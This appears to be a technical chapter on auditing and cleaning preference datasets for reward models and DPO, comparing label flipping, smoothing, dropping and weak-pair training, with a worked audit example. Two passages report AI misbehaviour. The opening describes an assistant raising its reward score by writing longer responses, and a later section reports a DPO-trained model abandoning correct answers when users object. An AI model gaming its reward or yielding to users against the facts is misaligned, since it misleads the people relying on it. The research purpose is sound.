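As with forced guesses, the reward model learns to favour longer responses, and more labels from the same raters would strengthen the bias. An assistant trained on its scores can then raise its score by writing more. A small share of errors in the same direction can therefore do more harm than a larger share of random ones, so an auditor needs to know what the errors have in common as well as how many there are.

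### Flipping and softening labels

Argilla's comparison of Notus with Zephyr showed how hard it is to measure how much cleaning improves a trained model. Wang and colleagues tried a more controlled comparison, using reward models they had trained on separate tenths of HH-RLHF, divided by score gap. The models trained on the two tenths with the smallest gaps did worse than guessing. Those trained on the next two were right about half the time, and the rest learned useful preferences. The tenth with the largest gaps did not produce the best model on its own, because the model quickly fitted it using surface patterns.

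Accuracy improved when the researchers flipped the labels in the two weakest tenths and retrained. Many of those labels were probably inverted, but accuracy would also improve if the flipped labels were the sincere preferences of a minority.

They also tried label smoothing, which tells the model to be less certain of each label. If $d$ is the score gap, the loss for a pair becomes

$$-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(d) - \alpha\log\sigma(-d)$$

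This loss is lowest when the model gives the label a probability of $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, widening the gap beyond 2.2 does not reduce the loss. The formula is also the average loss when labels are flipped at random at rate $\alpha$. Smoothing therefore limits overconfidence without finding or correcting any particular error.

Reward models trained on the uncorrected labels scored highest on the original validation labels, but their scores fluctuated on two other sets, one labeled by GPT-4 and one containing only pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the original label. Models trained with label flipping or label smoothing were steadier on all three. Wang and colleagues concluded that the uncorrected models had fitted the noise. An auditor who tests a cleaned dataset only against the original test labels may therefore miss an improvement, because a model that repeats the dataset's errors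 scores higher on those labels.

The team then trained assistants with the reward models. GPT-4 Turbo judged the assistants clearly better on harmful prompts when their reward model came from one of the new methods. The gain was smaller on 100 ordinary requests.

### Dropping compared with flipping

Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. In the main experiment, they finetuned Llama 3 8B on the chosen responses and then trained it on the pairs with DPO. A reward model that had taken no part in the cleaning scored the trained models' answers. These are the average scores when a majority of six other reward models decided which labels were suspect:

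| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect pairs dropped | Suspect labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Five methods of finding suspect labels were each tested with both dropping and flipping on the four datasets, which gives 20 comparisons. Dropping the flagged records raised the average score above that of the uncleaned data in 13 comparisons, and flipping their labels did so in 3. Flipping helps only if the label is inverted, whereas dropping also removes records with other problems, such as the poor prompts in many of the flagged HelpSteer2 records.

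The majority vote was the best method overall, and its results mostly held up in other settings. Combined with dropping, it raised the score in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm. The benefit of cleaning evidently depends on the dataset. Across five base models, the same method raised the score in all ten cases on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only five of ten on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

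Some other results are hard to attribute to label quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, dropping only the pairs that all six models opposed cut the score to 3.27, while the majority rule, which drops those same pairs and more, reached 8.48. The second measure is the share of 200 prompts on which GPT-4o judged that the cleaned model won or tied. It makes every method look better than it is because ties count in the method's favor. If two equally good models tie on 30% of prompts, each wins or ties on 65%. On UltraFeedback, dropping the pairs with the lowest score gaps gave a win-or-tie rate of 68% even though the average score fell from 4.11 to 3.89.

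Yeh and Li recommend dropping 20–30% of the data when a method needs a fixed share. They tested shares from 10% to 40% with two methods on each dataset. Dropping 20% or 30% gave the best win-or-tie rate in five of the eight cases, but the best average score in only three. Dropping 10% gave the best average score in four, so an auditor has little reason to start with a larger cut.

### A smaller mixture that trained better models

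Djuhera and colleagues used cleaning to build a new dataset, UltraMix, from the five open datasets that they had scored with the reward model FsfairX. The best of the five was TuluDPO, the preference data for Ai2's Tülu 3. The first version of UltraMix kept a pair only if:

- a language model rated the prompt good or excellent, and harder than "very easy";
- FsfairX scored the chosen response above the rejected one;
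- the chosen response's score was above the bottom quarter for its dataset, or in the top fifth for the code dataset.

After removing duplicates, they had 170,000 pairs. This version did worse than TuluDPO on some tests of code and instruction-following, so they added 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, and then 3,000 pairs from information-seeking and reasoning tasks. The final 190,000 pairs are 30% fewer than in TuluDPO. The table gives the average over 14 benchmarks:

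| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| TuluDPO without the pairs that FsfairX ranks the other way | 54.94 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, first version | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, final version | 56.04 | 62.05 |
| UltraMix recipe without the check on order | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| All five datasets with only the check on order | 51.74 | 57.77 |

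The final version also beat all five source datasets on six other models, leading TuluDPO by 1.1 to 1.9 points. Part of the Llama gain may not be genuine, because the largest improvement was on TruthfulQA, whose questions are in the original UltraFeedback. Without that benchmark, the lead over TuluDPO falls from 2.1 to 1.7 points.

Dropping the pairs that FsfairX ranked opposite to their labels, and changing nothing else, gives the cleanest evidence about label errors. This raised the average score by 0.5 to 1.5 points with each of the five datasets and both models. On TuluDPO, this step alone worked at least as well as the first version of UltraMix.

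Most of UltraMix's remaining lead came from restoring pairs that had been removed. The 20,000 restored pairs account for 1.9 of the 2.1 points that Llama gained over TuluDPO, and 1.6 of Qwen's 2.5. The last 3,000 added 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen, though the quality filter had rejected them because their prompts were only "average". A filter that looks sensible for each record can still remove pairs that would improve the model.

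### The case for weak pairs

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference between two responses can matter more than the quality of either. This challenges the assumption behind much of this cleaning, that better responses make better training data.

Their simplest experiment counted bold headings. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 per response on average. Finetuning it to imitate responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. Using DPO to prefer three headings to two raised it to 81.1, far beyond anything in the data, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. With the labels reversed, the average fell to 1.1, and with three headings in both responses it hardly changed (6.1). DPO had taught the model to write more or fewer headings, rather than to match the number in the preferred responses.

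The same approach worked for general ability. The researchers took the Tülu 3 prompts and had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one. They used these pairs to train Tülu 3 8B from its checkpoint before preference training:

| Model or training data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen responses | 57.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B before preference training | 57.2 |
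| After training on the weak pairs | 63.4 |
| After training on the original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

The original pairs include responses from models as large as 72 billion parameters, and scoring them with GPT-4o cost about $10,000, while the weak pairs needed no rater. Even pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models raised the average to 59.3, though the better of those two models scores only 45.8.

The researchers then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, always labelling the larger model's response as chosen. Results improved as the quality gap grew, up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B one made the student worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that this training lowered the probability of both responses, which were much better than the student's own.

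GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of the weak pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average score of 62.9, no better than the 63.4 from the size rule, so changing about one label in five made little difference. But the disagreements were probably concentrated in pairs whose responses were close in quality, and some of GPT-4o's labels will have been wrong, so the result doesn't show that a model can tolerate 20% clear errors.

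Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ measure how closely the stronger teacher, the weaker teacher and the student match the ideal classifier, with 1 for a perfect match. Training can improve the student if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, e$$

Here $e$ measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors. The left side depends on the gap between the teachers, so both teachers can be worse than the student. In a model with very many parameters, unrelated errors hardly ever line up, so $e$ is close to zero.

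Ai2 adopted the method for *Olmo 3*, whose developers report that reinforcement learning worked better after this stage than without it. Others have reused the data, but according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), a first DPO run on Ai2's pairs made the model less accurate. After the developers switched off two mechanisms that spread work among the parts of the network, DPO made the model more helpful while preserving its reasoning. They had seen no such drop in accuracy with a model of the ordinary design, so the labels probably did not cause it.

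### What the winning model does consistently

If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, any habit that distinguishes them also predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for this. If a feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen responses and $p_r$ of the rejected ones, someone who looks only at that feature can guess the label with accuracy

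$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

For example, if the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 75% of the time. A larger dataset from the same two models doesn't change that.

The researchers took the prompts from an Ai2 preference dataset and had pairs of models write new responses. For pairs of Qwen3 models, the chosen response was longer about 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the original data, where an LLM rater had judged responses from many models. Training a small Olmo 2 model on the original data raised its average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while training on data from single pairs of models lowered it by a mean of 0.14 points.

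Length can't be the whole explanation, because responses from pairs of Olmo 2 models had almost no length difference and still gave poor training results. For one of these model pairs, a simple classifier that saw only formatting, such as bold text and hash marks, ranked a chosen response above a rejected one 83% of the time on mathematics problems.

Drawing responses from nine models, still without a rater, improved results for three of four student models. This fits the explanation that habits specific to one model were the problem, but the gains were well below those from the judged data. Geng and colleagues had found no such deficit. The two teams used different students, generators and benchmarks, so neither result refutes the other.

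*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying problem in Olmo 3 7B. When a user objected to a correct factual answer, the model switched to a wrong one 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after it. The DPO data contains 125,000 pairs that follow the size rule, 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 longer conversations. Training on the size-rule pairs alone raised the rate to 35%, while training on the judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full dataset's increase.

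Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses under the size rule, gives in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. This difference isn't visible in any individual pair. Only 11 pairs in the whole dataset contain a factual correction by the user, and in those the assistant is right to accept it. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs that a data-tracing method had linked to the behaviour, but the behaviour didn't decline. Reversing the labels cut the rate to 0.6%, but it would also teach the trained model to prefer the weaker model's answers.

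The remedy for this problem is to change which models write the responses, since an auditor can't solve it by treating records one at a time. The warning sign is a dataset in which the same model's response is always preferred. Across 15 student models trained on responses from different pairs of generators, the ratio of the two generators' rates of giving in explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' own rates. Testing the generators before building the dataset would therefore have revealed the risk.

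### Where the two views conflict

Neither side defends inverted labels. Geng and colleagues found that pairs with inverted labels do harm, and Djuhera and colleagues found that removing such pairs helps. Near ties are also of little use on either view.

UltraMix drops many correctly ordered pairs whose responses are both poor, while Geng and colleagues' results suggest keeping them. The better choice depends largely on how the developer will use the data. In one of Geng and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.9 at the start, 56.1 after imitating the chosen responses from weak pairs, and 64.5 after DPO on the same pairs instead. Yeh and Li's models imitated the chosen responses before DPO, so part of the benefit of dropping weak pairs in their tests may have come from removing bad examples. An auditor should drop such pairs from data that a model will imitate, but can usually keep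 them for DPO.

Safety data needs more caution. If both responses help a burglar, DPO teaches the model to prefer one way of helping over the other, and tests of mathematics or general knowledge won't reveal the damage. Such a pair needs a new, safe response or should be dropped.

The evidence also conflicts on whether preference data needs a rater at all. Labeling the larger model's response as the better one is inexpensive and mostly right, and the scattered errors seem to do little harm. The main weakness of this rule is that it also favors the larger model's consistent faults, so developers who use it need to compare patterns in the models' responses, not just check a sample of labels.

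### A thousand flagged pairs and 20 hours

Suppose a committee of reward models has flagged 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs in a dataset used only for DPO. The budget covers 20 hours of reading, enough for 300 readings at four minutes a pair. The counts are invented.

1. **Look for a shared cause.** Of the flagged pairs, 200 come from one source. The auditor reads 10 flagged and 10 unflagged pairs from that source, and all 20 labels are inverted. The import script turns out to have swapped two fields. Correcting it relabels the entire source, including pairs that the committee missed.
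2. **Sample the rest.** The committee was unanimous on 300 of the remaining pairs and split on 500. The auditor reads 40 from each group.

| Group | Inverted | Correct | No right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, 40 read | 28 | 4 | 8 |
| Split, 40 read | 10 | 20 | 10 |

3. **Choose a treatment for the unread pairs.** In the unanimous group, 28 of the 32 labels that could be right or wrong are inverted, and the 95% interval for that share starts at 71%. Flipping is reasonable there. In the split group, correct labels outnumber inverted ones two to one, so the auditor keeps them.
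4. **Spend the other 200 readings where the treatment does most damage.** Flipping spoils a correct label in about 10% of the unanimous group, while keeping leaves an inverted label in about 25% of the split group. The auditor therefore reads 200 more split pairs, and keeps, flips or drops each one individually.

If the samples are representative, the 1,000 flagged pairs end up like this:

| Treatment | Correct labels | Wrong labels | No right label | Dropped |
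|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 280 | 535 | 185 | 0 |
| Flip everything | 535 | 280 | 185 | 0 |
| Drop everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| The plan above | 724 | 91 | 117 | 68 |
| The same plan, but dropping the unread unanimous pairs | 542 | 65 | 65 | 328 |

Before flipping the 260 unread unanimous pairs, the auditor should check what the flips have in common. If the newly chosen response is nearly always the longer one, the committee may be adding its own bias to the data, and the 26 or so wrong flips would all push the model in the same direction. In that case, dropping the 260 pairs is safer and loses about 182 usable pairs, less than 2% of the dataset.
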